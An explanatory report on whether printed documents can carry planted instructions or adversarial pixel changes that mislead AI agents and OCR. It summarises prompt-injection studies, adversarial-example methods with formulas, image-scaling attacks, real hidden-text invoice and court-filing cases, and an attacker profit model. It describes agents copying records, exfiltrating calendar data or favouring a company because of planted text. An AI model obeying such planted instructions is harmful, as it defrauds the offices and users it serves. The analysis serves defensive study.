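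Li and Chen (2026), in *Extended to Reality*, drew the distinction explicitly. They wrote text on objects such as whiteboards in offices, homes and a suburban neighborhood, and checked whether a model would misdescribe the place. They sorted the answers into four groups:

- The model did what the text ordered, for example by calling an office a library.
- The text changed how the model understood the scene, so that it described something that looked to it like a library.
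- The model mentioned the text without being misled.
- The text had no effect.

Their success rates combine the first two groups, so they don't show how often the models obeyed. The combined rate in real settings was 52.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 55.8% for GPT-4o mini. These figures come from 216 pictures, but the researchers made some of them by altering the originals in five ways, such as blurring or darkening them. If they altered every original in all five ways, there were only 36 originals.

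The smart-glasses study provides somewhat clearer evidence of obedience. In the refusal task, the text told the model not to analyze the scene and to output something else instead. It made no claim about the scene that the model could have believed, so the successes show that some models follow printed commands. The average success rate across the twelve models was 34%, with two at 100% and two at zero. Commands to use a profane word worked only 7% of the time, perhaps because developers train models to avoid such language. The texts about stairs, which combined a command with a false statement, averaged 49%, but the tasks differ in too many ways to conclude that adding a false statement makes a command more effective.

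TrendAI's passport test is the clearest case of an agent obeying printed instructions, because no belief about the passport holder, true or false, would have given it a reason to copy other people's records. The agent may still have been wrong about where the passage came from, since the text looked like part of the bank's procedure. That would be an example of the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured.

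The difference matters to an office because each problem needs a different remedy. The office can catch a false amount by checking with the supplier, but that check won't stop its agent from obeying a command to skip a step or copy a record. Having the agent ignore every instruction in a document wouldn't solve the problem either, because the agent has to follow the legitimate ones, such as the payment account and due date on an invoice, just as a driver has to follow a road sign's direction to turn.

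### How well current models resist

Most of the models in these studies are old. GPT-4o came out in 2024, and even the newest models in the smart-glasses study date from 2025. Developers have since made large improvements, at least on their own tests.

In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the success of attacks depended heavily on the type of work. VentureBeat reports that one attack failed in all 200 attempts when the model was writing code in a restricted setting. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without the additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. Such an agent usually works from pictures of the screen, so this is the closest of Anthropic's tests to reading a scanned page.

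The increase over repeated attempts was slower than chance alone would produce. If every attempt had had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the total would have reached 79% after eight attempts:

1 − (1 − 0.178)⁸ ≈ 0.79

It actually took 200. Probably some test situations were easy to exploit, while others resisted however often the attacker tried. So if a sender's first letter fails, the next one probably has a lower chance of success than the first did.

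Later models did better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 scenarios in which it operated a web browser. Even if those scenarios were a fair sample of real attacks, that result would be consistent with a true success rate of about 2%. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8.

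Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, describes the model as the company's most resistant so far to planted instructions on an outside test. If that is the Gray Swan test, unchanged, the attack success rate was below 2.0%. The system card for the company's newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, also has a section on prompt injection in agents, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

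The tests that showed these improvements used code, computer screens and web pages, where hostile text is more likely than in a stack of invoices. An agent that resists a strange command on a web page might still act on a sentence that looks like a normal part of its task, as Howard's two assistants did with the extra quiz problem.

The results also may not hold for other companies' models. Under the same conditions in the smart-glasses study, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed 12% of the printed texts at one meter and Gemini 3 Flash followed 41%. OpenAI now monitors its GPT-6 Astra model for misaligned behavior whenever outside customers have it use tools. This monitoring might catch an agent doing something its user never asked for, but it doesn't measure how often planted instructions succeed. The newer training also doesn't help an office that still runs a model from 2024 or 2025, perhaps because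 the model is cheap or because replacing it would mean retesting the whole system.

### The gap between the printed page and the agent

None of these studies printed a document, scanned it and gave the scan to an agent that could use an office's tools. TrendAI tested the later steps, from extracted text to a change in a database, while the camera studies tested the earlier ones, from print to a model's answer or a vehicle's next move. Multiplying their success rates would not give a meaningful figure for the whole process, because they used different models, texts and tasks.

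The whole process would probably work against a vulnerable model. The invoice tests by Berghaus and colleagues showed that models can read ordinary print on a scanned page, and a typical office scan is easier to read than a sign photographed from two meters away.

Other differences may make planted instructions less likely to work in an office. A sign in a hallway may be the only writing in the picture, and the model has to decide what it means for the task. A planted sentence on an invoice appears among dozens of names, dates and amounts, and the agent has a specific list of things to extract. It might ignore the sentence because it belongs in none of the fields. In TrendAI's test, an agent with a similar list followed the planted passage anyway, but without an overall success rate, we can't tell how often that happens.

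A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could print two copies of the same invoice, one with a planted sentence and one without, scan both on ordinary office equipment, and give them to agents with working tools and invented data. They would count the changes each agent made to the records, since an agent's written answer may leave out an action it took. The clean copy would show how often the agent makes the same mistake without the planted sentence, as InternVL did when it drove on with no sign present.

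## Can print say one thing to a person and another to a machine?

The commands in those experiments were legible, so anyone who looked at the signs could have noticed them. Adversarial examples can avoid notice by looking normal to people. Researchers have made them for more than a decade, mostly as digital files, but the alterations often stop working when printed.

### How to compute an adversarial example

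An image classifier gives each possible label a probability. To attack it, someone starts with an ordinary picture and uses calculus to work out, for every pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would make the correct label less likely. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, give the simplest version of the method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

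Here x is the original picture, x′ is the altered one and y is the correct label. J is the model's error, which rises as the probability of the correct label falls. The term ∇ₓ J gives how quickly the error grows as each pixel gets brighter, and "sign" keeps only the direction, +1 or −1. The number ε is the size of the change. On the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, people see a change of 16 or less as faint noise or don't notice it. Each change is small, but a picture has many thousands of pixels, and the changes all push the model toward a larger error.

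More refined methods take many small steps and recalculate after each one. All of them need the model's internal values, or those of a similar model whose adversarial examples also work on the target.

Kurakin and colleagues printed altered pictures on an office printer, photographed the printouts with a phone and measured the "destruction rate", the share of successful digital attacks that no longer worked. The rate was 12.5% for the one-step method with ε at 16, and 90.3% for a refined method with ε at 4 that aimed for the label the model considered least likely. The refined changes depend on exact relations between neighboring pixels, which printing and photographing disturb. In separate digital tests, changes in brightness or contrast had little effect on the attacks, but blur, noise and file compression destroyed up to 80–90% of the refined ones.

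### Averaging over likely distortions

An attacker who expects distortion can plan for it. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced a method called expectation over transformation, which looks for one alteration that works on average across many simulated distortions. It chooses the altered picture x′ that maximizes

E[log P(y* | t(x′))] − λ · E[d(t(x′), t(x))]

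- T is the attacker's list of likely distortions, such as rotation, blur or dim light, and t is one distortion drawn from it at random.
- t(x′) is the altered picture after that distortion, which is what the model receives.
- P(y* | t(x′)) is the probability the model then gives to y*, the wrong label the attacker wants.
- E is the average over many random draws of t.
- d(t(x′), t(x)) measures how different the altered and original pictures look after the same distortion.
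- λ sets how heavily the method penalizes visible differences.

The logarithm makes the method favor alterations that work consistently across viewing conditions. Suppose one alteration gives the wrong label a probability of 99% on a sharp image but 1% on a blurred one, and another gives it 60% on both. The average logarithm is about −2.31 for the first and −0.51 for the second, so the method selects the second.

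Athalye and colleagues used the method to color a 3D-printed turtle, which a classifier labeled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from different angles. However, an alteration generally has to be larger and more visible to withstand a wider range of distortions.

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) reports that black and white stickers on a stop sign made a classifier choose the attackers' label in every laboratory picture and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. A reply, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), found that the same sign didn't fool standard detectors, which have to find the sign in a whole street scene, whereas a classifier only has to label it.

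The attacker can also use real equipment instead of simulating it. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) printed and photographed six pictures after every step of the calculation and used the result to choose the next step. A classifier recognized five of the six unaltered pictures on paper. An ordinary digital attack with ε at 4 reduced this to three, and the version that used the printer and camera reduced it to zero. Six pictures are too few for a reliable rate, but the result shows that printing doesn't always destroy invisible changes. An attacker mailing an invoice would rarely have access to the recipient's scanner to use this method.

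### Ballots that look blank

The test closest to office scanning used ballots. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) considers a dishonest ballot printer who alters the blank bubbles so that a machine counts some of them as marked. The researchers trained six classifiers to tell blank bubbles from marked ones, printed altered blanks on an office laser printer and scanned them at 200 dots per inch.

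A black-and-white laser printer imitates gray with patterns of black dots, a technique called dithering, which replaces the attacker's precise shades with a coarse texture. In digital form, with ε at 16, the attack fooled all six classifiers on every blank bubble. After printing and scanning, two classifiers read every bubble correctly, two made some errors, and one was very vulnerable. The sixth, a simple linear model that would have been too inaccurate for real elections even without the attack, was misled almost every time.

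A program removed printing noise from the scans before they were classified. The attackers had not planned for this step and might have done better if they had. The researchers judged for themselves that the changes were invisible on paper and did not test this on voters.

An attack on ballots could change an election result even if it rarely works. Suppose one candidate has 45% of the ballots, a rival has 43%, and 12% of voters leave that race blank. If the machine counts 10% of the rival's altered bubbles as votes, the rival gains 1.2 percentage points from the blank ballots. The machine also reads a second mark on 10% of the leader's ballots. If 30% of those voters submit their ballots anyway, the leader loses 1.35 points and the rival wins. An attack that usually fails can therefore benefit a company that prints thousands of forms, but not someone who sends a single invoice.

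### Words that software reads as their opposites

Text recognition is harder to attack than image labeling, because the attacker usually wants a particular wrong word that makes sense in its sentence. Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, attacked version 4 of Tesseract, a free OCR program whose neural network reads a whole line at a time. With full access to the program, they added faint gray marks to images of 120 words in 16 typefaces to make Tesseract read each word as its opposite, such as "absence" for "presence". The attack worked on over 90% of the words in most typefaces and on 79% in the typeface where it worked least often.

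They then altered whole documents. One email said the United States would increase its forces in Afghanistan, but Tesseract read "decrease". In another, it read the date of a dinner as Thursday, May 21 instead of Tuesday, May 19. Both misreadings were plausible English, so a grammar check would not have caught them.

Song and Shmatikov showed one success in print, where Tesseract read a scanned "superiority" as "inferiority". The alteration was about five times as large as in the digital examples and made the word look dirty. They scanned it at 72 dots per inch, far below the 200–300 usual for office documents. Changes strong enough to survive scanning generally made Tesseract reject the image as too noisy. They don't report how many printed words failed, so the success rate is unknown.

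The digital attack also didn't work on other programs. The older version of Tesseract cuts a line into separate letters before reading it, which disrupted an attack designed for whole lines. Another program, OCRopus, turns every pixel pure black or white, which erases faint gray marks. Even within Tesseract 4, an attacker could not reuse an altered word by pasting it into a different document, because how the network reads a word depends on the words around it.

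Chen and Xu (2020), in *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks*, tried to make the changes look ordinary rather than invisible. They confined the changes to the shape of a watermark, or to the edges of letters, where they resembled poor printing. On a Chinese OCR model whose internals they knew, the watermark produced the intended wrong text in 60.8% of 158 sentences and the edge version in 87.3%. They also changed what OCR read for the number on a driver's license and the revenue figures in a company's annual report.

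When Chen and Xu gave the same images to Tesseract, it made some error in more than 80% of cases but produced the attack's intended text in less than 20%. Three different versions of the attack all scored 19.6%, possibly because Tesseract already confused some of the similar-looking characters they had chosen. A watermark with no attack in it caused errors in 17.1% of the sentences. They didn't print anything, but a slight digital blur lowered the edge version's success from 87.3% to 48.7%, and scattered black and white specks lowered it to 3.8%.

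Small marks in solid black might survive better on paper. In *When Vision Fails*, Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023) added accent-like marks to letters, which misled models published by Facebook, Microsoft, IBM and Google, while people still understood the text. A printer reproduces such marks like ordinary accents, though a scanner's clean-up step could remove the smallest ones.

### Checks that software reads twice

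Faint grays don't work against systems that read pages in pure black and white, as many check readers do, so an attacker has to switch whole pixels from black to white or back. Balkanski, Chase and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (2020) that changing a few pixels can be enough to cause a misreading. Their program flips one pixel at a time, measures how far the system's confidence in the correct answer falls, and keeps the flips that lower it most. To hide the changes, it flips only pixels on the edges of letters.

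Researchers took images of 100 printed four-letter words that the text-recognition program Tesseract had read correctly. For about half of them, flipping a single pixel made Tesseract read a different English word. The researchers did not count misreadings that were not English words.

They also licensed check-reading software from companies that supply most of the major US banks. A check states its amount in figures and again in words. The software reads each with a separate model and flags the check if the two readings disagree or either model's confidence is low. This is a good defense against ordinary mistakes. If each model misread 1% of checks independently, both would be wrong on only one check in 10,000, and their wrong amounts would seldom match.

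A deliberate attack removes that independence. Balkanski and colleagues first weakened both models' confidence in the true amount, then looked for a wrong amount that both rated fairly likely, and finally altered the figures and the words to push both models toward it. The attack succeeded on 19 of 111 checks (17.1%). In one case, both models read a $401 check as $701 with at least 80% confidence. In about three-quarters of the successes, both models assigned the wrong amount at least 50% confidence, so flagging low-confidence readings would have missed many of them.

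For these high-confidence successes, the program changed an average of about 12 pixels in the figures and 15 in the words. It also needed about 1,600 trial readings of the figures and 8,800 of the words, each with a confidence score that a bank customer depositing a check would not normally see. The paper gives no success rate for fooling just one of the two models on the same checks, so it doesn't show how much protection the second reading added.

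The altered checks were digital images. Balkanski and colleagues suggest that an attacker could avoid printing by feeding an image file to a phone's banking app instead of a photo. That is a realistic danger for mobile deposits, but it isn't an attack on paper. A printer can make a dot as small as one pixel at 300 dots per inch, about 0.085 millimeters wide, but the scanner's grid would rarely line up with it, and speck-removal software might delete it.

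An office can use the same defense to protect the amount on an invoice, though not the other details. One program reads the total, another reads the individual lines, and the office checks that the lines add up to the total. The readings need to be independent, since a single model that reads both could make related errors. An ordinary program should do the check, because a language model could follow a planted instruction to overlook a mismatch.

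### A newer document reader

These OCR attacks are several years old, and offices increasingly use vision-language models instead. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (Sun, Li and colleagues, August 2026) reports an attack on DeepSeek-OCR, a model that converts a whole page into text. The paper assumes the attacker can submit pages and see the returned text but not the model's confidence or internal values. The attack program adds a random pattern of faint noise to the page, then tries the opposite pattern, and uses the difference between the two outputs to decide how to change the page next. It could make up to 181 attempts per page.

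The first aim was to damage the text until its similarity to the original was 5% or less. None of the nine test pages met that standard. On a separate demonstration page, not among the nine, the model got stuck in a loop, and its output grew from 7,775 characters to 27,411. The second aim was to make the model write text chosen by the attacker, and this failed. Looping or garbled output could disrupt an office's work, but it would be hard to use for stealing money.

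Nine failures are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 28%, and the standard for success was strict enough to exclude a page with one wrong bank account number. The attackers also chose to work with little information, but DeepSeek-OCR's weights are public, so a real attacker could compute changes directly from the model's internal values. Sun and colleagues state that their work doesn't cover printing and scanning, so it can't show whether even the garbling would survive on paper.

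Defenses against such alterations are also unproven for office documents. In *TopoReformer*, Kumar, Aravinthakashan and colleagues (2025) describe existing defenses as often tied to a particular model and still vulnerable to attackers who adapt. They tested their own method, which cleans up an image before OCR, on standard datasets of single handwritten characters rather than full pages of print.

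### Text that appears when software shrinks an image

An image can also hide an instruction that becomes legible only when an AI service shrinks the image for its model. The simplest way to shrink an image is to keep one pixel from each small block and discard the rest. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) gives the example of reducing a grid of 4 × 4 pixels to 2 × 2. Only four of the sixteen pixels affect the result, so an attacker can put one picture in those four and use the other twelve to disguise it.

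More sophisticated scaling methods blend neighboring pixels but often give some much more weight than others. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) identifies this unequal weighting as the root cause of the attacks. One way to prevent them is area scaling, which averages all the pixels in a region.

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), a report by the security company Trail of Bits, applied the idea to planted instructions. The researchers uploaded a harmless-looking picture to Gemini CLI, a Google AI tool operated by typed commands. The smaller version of the picture contained an instruction that led the tool to send the user's calendar data to the attacker's email address. The tool's settings allowed it to act without asking the user. Related attacks worked on several other products, including Gemini's website and Google Assistant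 on a phone.

In this attack, the model receives a different version of the image from the one the person sees. The model reads its version correctly, which distinguishes the attack from an adversarial example. In Vertex AI Studio, one of the affected products, the screen kept showing the full-size picture while the model received the small one.

Trail of Bits tested image files and reported no test on paper. The method would probably not work after printing, because it depends on the exact position and brightness of individual pixels. The researchers also had to identify which scaling program each product used. An A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch has about 2,480 × 3,508 pixels. If software shrank it to 924 × 1,307 by the simplest method, it would keep roughly one pixel in seven. A shift of one pixel (0.085 millimeters) would make the software keep pixels from the disguise instead of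 the message. Printers change the pixels by dithering, and scanners then stretch and shift the page as they pull it through.

This reasoning applies to the published method, but not to every pattern that might look different at two sizes. It also doesn't apply to an office that accepts image files from customers. For such files, Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, and showing users the exact image that the model receives. Its strongest recommendation is that text in an image should never trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit approval.

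### Why legible text is easier to use

The best evidence for hidden alterations on paper comes from picture and ballot classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. For printed text, the evidence is a single, visibly dirty word tested on a 2018 version of Tesseract. None of these studies printed an altered document, scanned it at ordinary quality and gave it to a current vision-language model. An invoice that a clerk reads as $1,480 and a model reads as $7,480 is therefore possible in principle, but nobody in this research has demonstrated one on paper.

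A plain sentence avoids most of these difficulties. The sender doesn't need the model's internal values, thousands of trial readings or an exact copy of the office's scanner. The letters are much larger than the distortions that destroy altered pixels, and every step of the process is designed to preserve them. The model will almost certainly receive the sentence, though it often won't follow it. The same wording may also work on several models, as it did in the tests with printed signs. Song and Shmatikov's altered words, by contrast, failed on a different version of the same program.

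Altering pixels also achieves less than planting a written instruction, even when it works. Song and Shmatikov could replace a word only with one that looked somewhat similar, and the check attack could produce only amounts that were already among both models' possible readings. With a written instruction, an attacker can request anything the agent's tools allow.

Altered pixels can hide an instruction from people, while a printed sentence is usually visible unless the attacker uses a special ink, such as one that shows only under ultraviolet or infrared light. Hiding the instruction is worth the effort if people will inspect the page closely, or if the attacker prints a form that thousands of others will use. It matters much less in an office where nobody looks at the paper before the agent acts.

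## Has it been done for gain, and would it pay?

People have planted instructions for AI systems in emails, court filings, reports and web pages, often to make money. All the recorded cases are digital. There is no publicly confirmed case of anyone using, or trying to use, an instruction printed on paper for gain.

### Invoices written for two readers

The case closest to an attack on an accounts office dates from October 22, 2026, when financial controllers received emails with invoices for about $88,000 that appeared to come from a cybersecurity company. The emails used the names of the recipients' founders or chief executives and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire.

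Each email also contained instructions for an AI agent, in white, one-pixel type and in special characters that email programs don't display. According to Trent, the instructions were to forward the email and its PDF, unchanged, to an address at the recipient's company that looked like part of the accounts-payable process. The invoice would then have arrived from a colleague's mailbox instead of a stranger's. Such an agent routinely forwards invoices, so the request, like the extra problem in Howard's quiz, looked like part of the job.

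Sublime Security, which found the campaign, sells protection against such emails. Its *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*, which lists the company's October 26 report on the campaign, describes these attacks as fairly new and still changing quickly. When the company tested the email on several models, some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in a summary, and some recognized it as an attack and recommended reporting it. The email was clearly an attempt to make money, but Trent does not report that any agent at a targeted company forwarded it or that anyone paid, so the result is unknown.

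Another security company, Barracuda, found an email that similarly combined a dangerous attachment for the person with hidden text that could make an AI assistant present the message as urgent (Mascellino 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). It also described an invoice email whose hidden text told an assistant to add a false priority task for changing a vendor's payment details. Barracuda did not say how common such emails were.

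Each of these emails added a planted instruction to a fraud that could have worked without it. Many criminals still leave such instructions out. Microsoft (2026) detected more than a million fraudulent emails between August 3 and 5, each asking an accounts department to pay nearly $50,000. The emails included a fake invoice from the software company ServiceNow and an invented conversation between two executives. Comments left in the emails' code suggested that the criminals had used AI to write the templates, but Microsoft describes no instructions addressed to an AI reader.

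Criminals can now buy tools for planting instructions. Tarre (2026) reports in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* that the security company Proofpoint found subscriptions starting at about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages that contain hidden instructions. One sample PDF contained an instruction for an agent to send spreadsheets to the attacker. The advertisements show that sellers expect customers, but Proofpoint called the methods experimental and was uncertain how consistently agents would obey them.

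The open web has more examples. The security company Forcepoint found ten on live websites, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Google's researchers looked for others in a collection of 2–3 billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Some of these attempts aim directly at money. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency.

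Confirmed losses are rare by comparison. In May, Darktrace counted only a handful of confirmed victims (*Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler*, 2026). In November, Underhill wrote that Proofpoint had not established that criminals were using the techniques widely (*Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, 2026). Both companies sell security products and have a commercial reason to stress the danger, which makes their statements about its limits more believable.

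### Court filings and a company report

The people in the court cases were already taking part in a process and wanted it to go their way; they were not professional criminals. The Connecticut plaintiff who hid white 3-point text in a filing wanted any AI that read it to agree with the filing and help reverse a clerk's ruling. According to Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), the judge was reading the case on paper and noticed that some filings seemed to have odd stretches of white space, because the hidden words still took up room on the page.

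The attack could not have influenced the judge through software, because the court used no AI to process documents, according to Koebler's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (2026). The opposing lawyers might have used it, as many lawyers now do. The plaintiff called the text an audit of the court's systems, but kept hiding messages after the court's warning. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) lists a greeting and a link to a video among them. The judge withdrew the plaintiff's right to file electronically, so the plaintiff must deliver all later filings on paper, in person, which stops the use of white text.

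Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* reports that lawyers hid an instruction in a filing for the court's AI to apply only superficial legal scrutiny. The system flagged the hidden text, and the lawyers received fines of $16,000.

A third case involved publicity. RWA.io published a report on tokenized deposits, which are bank deposits recorded as digital tokens. The cover and page 9 contained instructions in transparent text for AI systems to present RWA.io as the leading platform in its field. In *I Found a Prompt Injection Attack*, Turrin describes uploading the report to four chatbots and asking for the recommended solution or leading source. ChatGPT, SuperGrok and Claude named RWA.io, though Claude also warned that the file contained hidden instructions. Gemini named something else.

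Turrin concludes that the hidden text deceived two of the four chatbots, but did not test a copy of the report without it. A company's own report may well make that company look like the leading source, so the chatbots might have given the same answers anyway. RWA.io's chief executive said the company had not known about the text and was looking for whoever added it. Turrin suspects an outside agency that formatted the report.

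The lack of a paper case is only moderate evidence that nobody has tried. The Connecticut filing came to light because of some blank space, and a researcher found the text in the RWA.io report by converting the file to plain text. An office that paid a false invoice might blame a careless clerk or an ordinary software error and never look for a planted instruction on the page. But ink on paper is visible, and many offices keep their scans, so a large campaign by mail would probably have left some trace.

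### A simple model of profit

Whether paper is worth an attacker's trouble depends on a few quantities:

Expected profit = N × p × G − N × c − D − F

- N is the number of documents sent.
- p is the chance that any one of them succeeds.
- G is the gain from each success, after paying anyone who helps to move the money.
- c is the cost of producing and sending one document.
- D is the cost of developing the attack.
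- F is the expected penalty, which is the chance of being traced multiplied by what the punishment would cost the attacker.

The figures in the table below are illustrative, since nobody has measured the success rates. They assume that a letter is 100 times as likely to succeed as an email, which probably overstates the letter's advantage. They also assume punishment would cost the attacker $100,000, and that the chance of being traced is 2% for the emails and 5% for the letters, because letters leave physical evidence.

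| Illustrative figures | Emailed invoice | Mailed invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Documents sent | 100,000 | 500 |
| Chance of success for each | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected number of successes | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cost of producing and sending each | $0.001 | $2 |
| Total production cost | $100 | $1,000 |
| Development cost | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| Expected penalty | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| Gain per success needed to break even | $4,100 | $20,000 |
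| Expected profit if each success brings $50,000 | $45,900 | $15,000 |

The development cost for email is a little more than a year's subscription to one of the tools Proofpoint found. The cost for paper is higher because those tools rely heavily on hidden text, which would not print. The sender would also have to build an imitation of the office's system to test the wording, although TrendAI's automated testing suggests that trying many versions need not cost much.

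On these assumptions, the paper attack would make a profit if each success brought in more than $20,000. The sums in the August and October emails are well above that, so the attack could be profitable. It would still be a poor choice for someone who could send the emails instead. The emails would earn $45,900 at $50,000 per success, and each successful letter would have to bring in $111,800 to match that.

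The break-even gain depends heavily on the chance of success. It would fall to $2,000 if one letter in 100 succeeded and rise to $200,000 if only one in 10,000 did. An office therefore can't assume it is safe when the possible gain is below $20,000.

In the United States, federal mail fraud and wire fraud, which covers email, each carry up to 20 years in prison. Someone who regarded prison as equivalent to losing $1 million would need about $110,000 per success from the letters and about $22,000 from the emails. The $16,000 fines in Brazil are a poor guide to the penalty for such a theft, because the lawyers were trying to influence a case and had not stolen from an accounts office.

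The calculation changes for a criminal who already sends false invoices by mail and only wants to add a sentence for the AI. This criminal already pays for the paper and stamps and already faces most of the risk of punishment. With 500 letters and a gain of $50,000 per success, the added sentence would cover its $4,000 development cost if it produced, on average, one extra success per 6,250 letters. But a clerk might notice the sentence and stop an invoice that would otherwise have gone through.

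### Choosing one victim or attacking everyone

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, studied this difference in costs in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010). Herley calls an attack scalable if its cost grows more slowly than the number of people attacked. Email fraud is scalable because, once the message is ready, doubling the number of recipients costs almost nothing. In a non-scalable attack, each additional victim costs about as much as the one before.

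An attacker who pays for each victim separately can't make money from average victims and has to find unusually valuable ones. According to Herley, this works only if the value is concentrated in a few victims and the attacker can tell who they are.

In the model, too, development costs matter less as the number of documents grows, but the production cost per success never falls below c/p. With the figures in the table, that minimum is $100 for email and $2,000 for letters, before any penalty. Sending more letters also creates more evidence and more chances for someone to report one.

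The valuable targets for a planted instruction are offices whose AI agents can move money or change payment details with little supervision. Outsiders usually can't tell which offices these are. A company may announce that it has bought an AI system for invoices, but it is less likely to say which model the system uses, what the system is allowed to do, and when a person has to approve its actions.

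A former employee or a genuine supplier might know those things. If such a person sent one carefully prepared letter with a 10% chance of success, and the other costs stayed the same, the gain would have to exceed about $90,000 for the letter to pay. That is roughly the amount on the October invoices. But the people who know an office best are also the easiest to trace. If the chance of being traced rose from 5% to 50%, the break-even gain would rise to about $540,000.

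### Cheaper crimes with paper

Justin Gilmer and four co-authors made a related argument about adversarial examples in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). Much of the research assumed that an attacker had to make changes too small for people to notice, but they looked for realistic situations that would force an attacker to do this and found no compelling one. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it down, which is easier than computing a pattern of stickers. Gilmer and colleagues argued that researchers should start from what an attacker wants and can do, since a real attacker will choose the easiest method that works.

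A criminal who wants to make money from paper has easier methods than planting instructions, such as stealing checks from the mail. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network analyzed this crime in *Mail Theft-Related Check Fraud* (2024). From late February to the end of August 2023, the bureau received 15,417 reports involving more than $688 million, or about $45,000 per report. The total includes attempts, so actual losses were lower.

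FinCEN found that criminals used old methods that require no knowledge of the bank's AI systems. They altered the stolen check and deposited it in 44% of cases, used it as a template for counterfeits in 26%, and deposited it with a false signature in 20%.

Thieves also sell stolen checks to other criminals. David Maimon, a criminologist at Georgia State University who tracks these sales on the messaging service Telegram, has found that the checks typically cost around $200, with business checks costing more than personal ones. At that price, a buyer who could get $5,000 from a check would recover what they paid for 25 checks if one of them worked. The buyer would also have to pay for an account to deposit the checks in and would risk prison, but could copy methods already known to work.

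Forged identity documents are cheaper still. In 2024 the journalist Joseph Cox bought images of fake documents for $15 each from a website called OnlyFake and used one to pass the identity check at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange. In August 2025 Dutch police and the FBI shut down VerifTools, a site that sold fake documents for as little as $9. The FBI linked the site to about $6.4 million in illegal income.

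These sites mostly sell images for people to upload, so someone repeating TrendAI's passport attack on a real bank could start with a cheap image and never print anything. A forged document is often enough on its own, because a criminal who only wants to open an account under a false name doesn't need to take control of the bank's agent.

This supports Gilmer and colleagues' argument, and so does the behavior of email criminals. Proofpoint said in July 2026 that attackers still relied mainly on methods that deceive people, because those methods work. For example, each of the million emails in August only had to convince someone in an accounts department that the boss had approved a bill.

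But the easiest method can change. If an office stops having people read its invoices, there is nobody for an email impersonating the boss to persuade, and planting an instruction for the AI agent may become the easiest method. Proofpoint expects more attacks on AI systems as companies deploy more of them. The argument that attackers choose the easiest method also describes only what most of them will do, and an office could still face an unusual attacker who can't use the common methods.

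### What might still make paper attractive

Letters might appeal to attackers because they don't pass through an email filter. Sublime Security's software flagged the October emails by looking for hidden text, invisible characters and unfamiliar senders, and can do so before an agent reads the message. An office may have no similar check for its paper mail.

Even a very good filter might not make paper the better choice, because email is cheap. Suppose a filter blocks 99 of every 100 emails in the earlier example. The attacker could send 10 million emails instead of 100,000. If the other costs stayed the same, the break-even gain would rise from $4,100 to $14,000, still less than the $20,000 for letters. But there may not be 10 million suitable addresses. If only a few thousand offices have agents worth attacking, a strong filter would make letters relatively more attractive.

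A second attraction is that an office may trust its own scans. An email carries technical information that can help show which domain sent it, whereas anyone can print any return address on an envelope. Mailroom staff usually send letters to the right department without checking whether the senders are genuine. Once scanned, a stranger's letter may enter the same queue as documents from known suppliers. This advantage is plausible, but nobody has measured how much more readily offices or their agents act on scanned letters than on emails.

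Planting instructions in a paper document makes the most sense for an applicant who has to submit one anyway. An office that handles loans or public benefits has asked for the document and intends to read it, so the applicant doesn't have to find a victim, buy a mailing list or get past a filter. Printing one more sentence costs almost nothing. Most of the people in the court cases were in this position, as was the job candidate in David C's example who put hidden text in a CV.

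The main risk to the applicant is being caught, because the document has their name on it. Suppose a planted sentence raises the chance of receiving a $20,000 benefit by five percentage points. It would then be worth $1,000 on average. If the penalty were $16,000, as in Brazil, the sentence would be profitable only if the chance of discovery were below about 6%. That chance would have to be lower still if discovery also ruined an application that might have succeeded honestly. Many people would never consider such a fraud, but an office that receives hundreds of thousands of applications would have a regular problem if even a small fraction of applicants tried it.

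An applicant could also misjudge the odds. The Connecticut plaintiff hid text addressed to an AI system that the court did not have, and kept hiding text after the court discovered it. A model of expected profit assumes that people weigh the odds sensibly, so it will not predict attempts by people who are angry, curious or joking.

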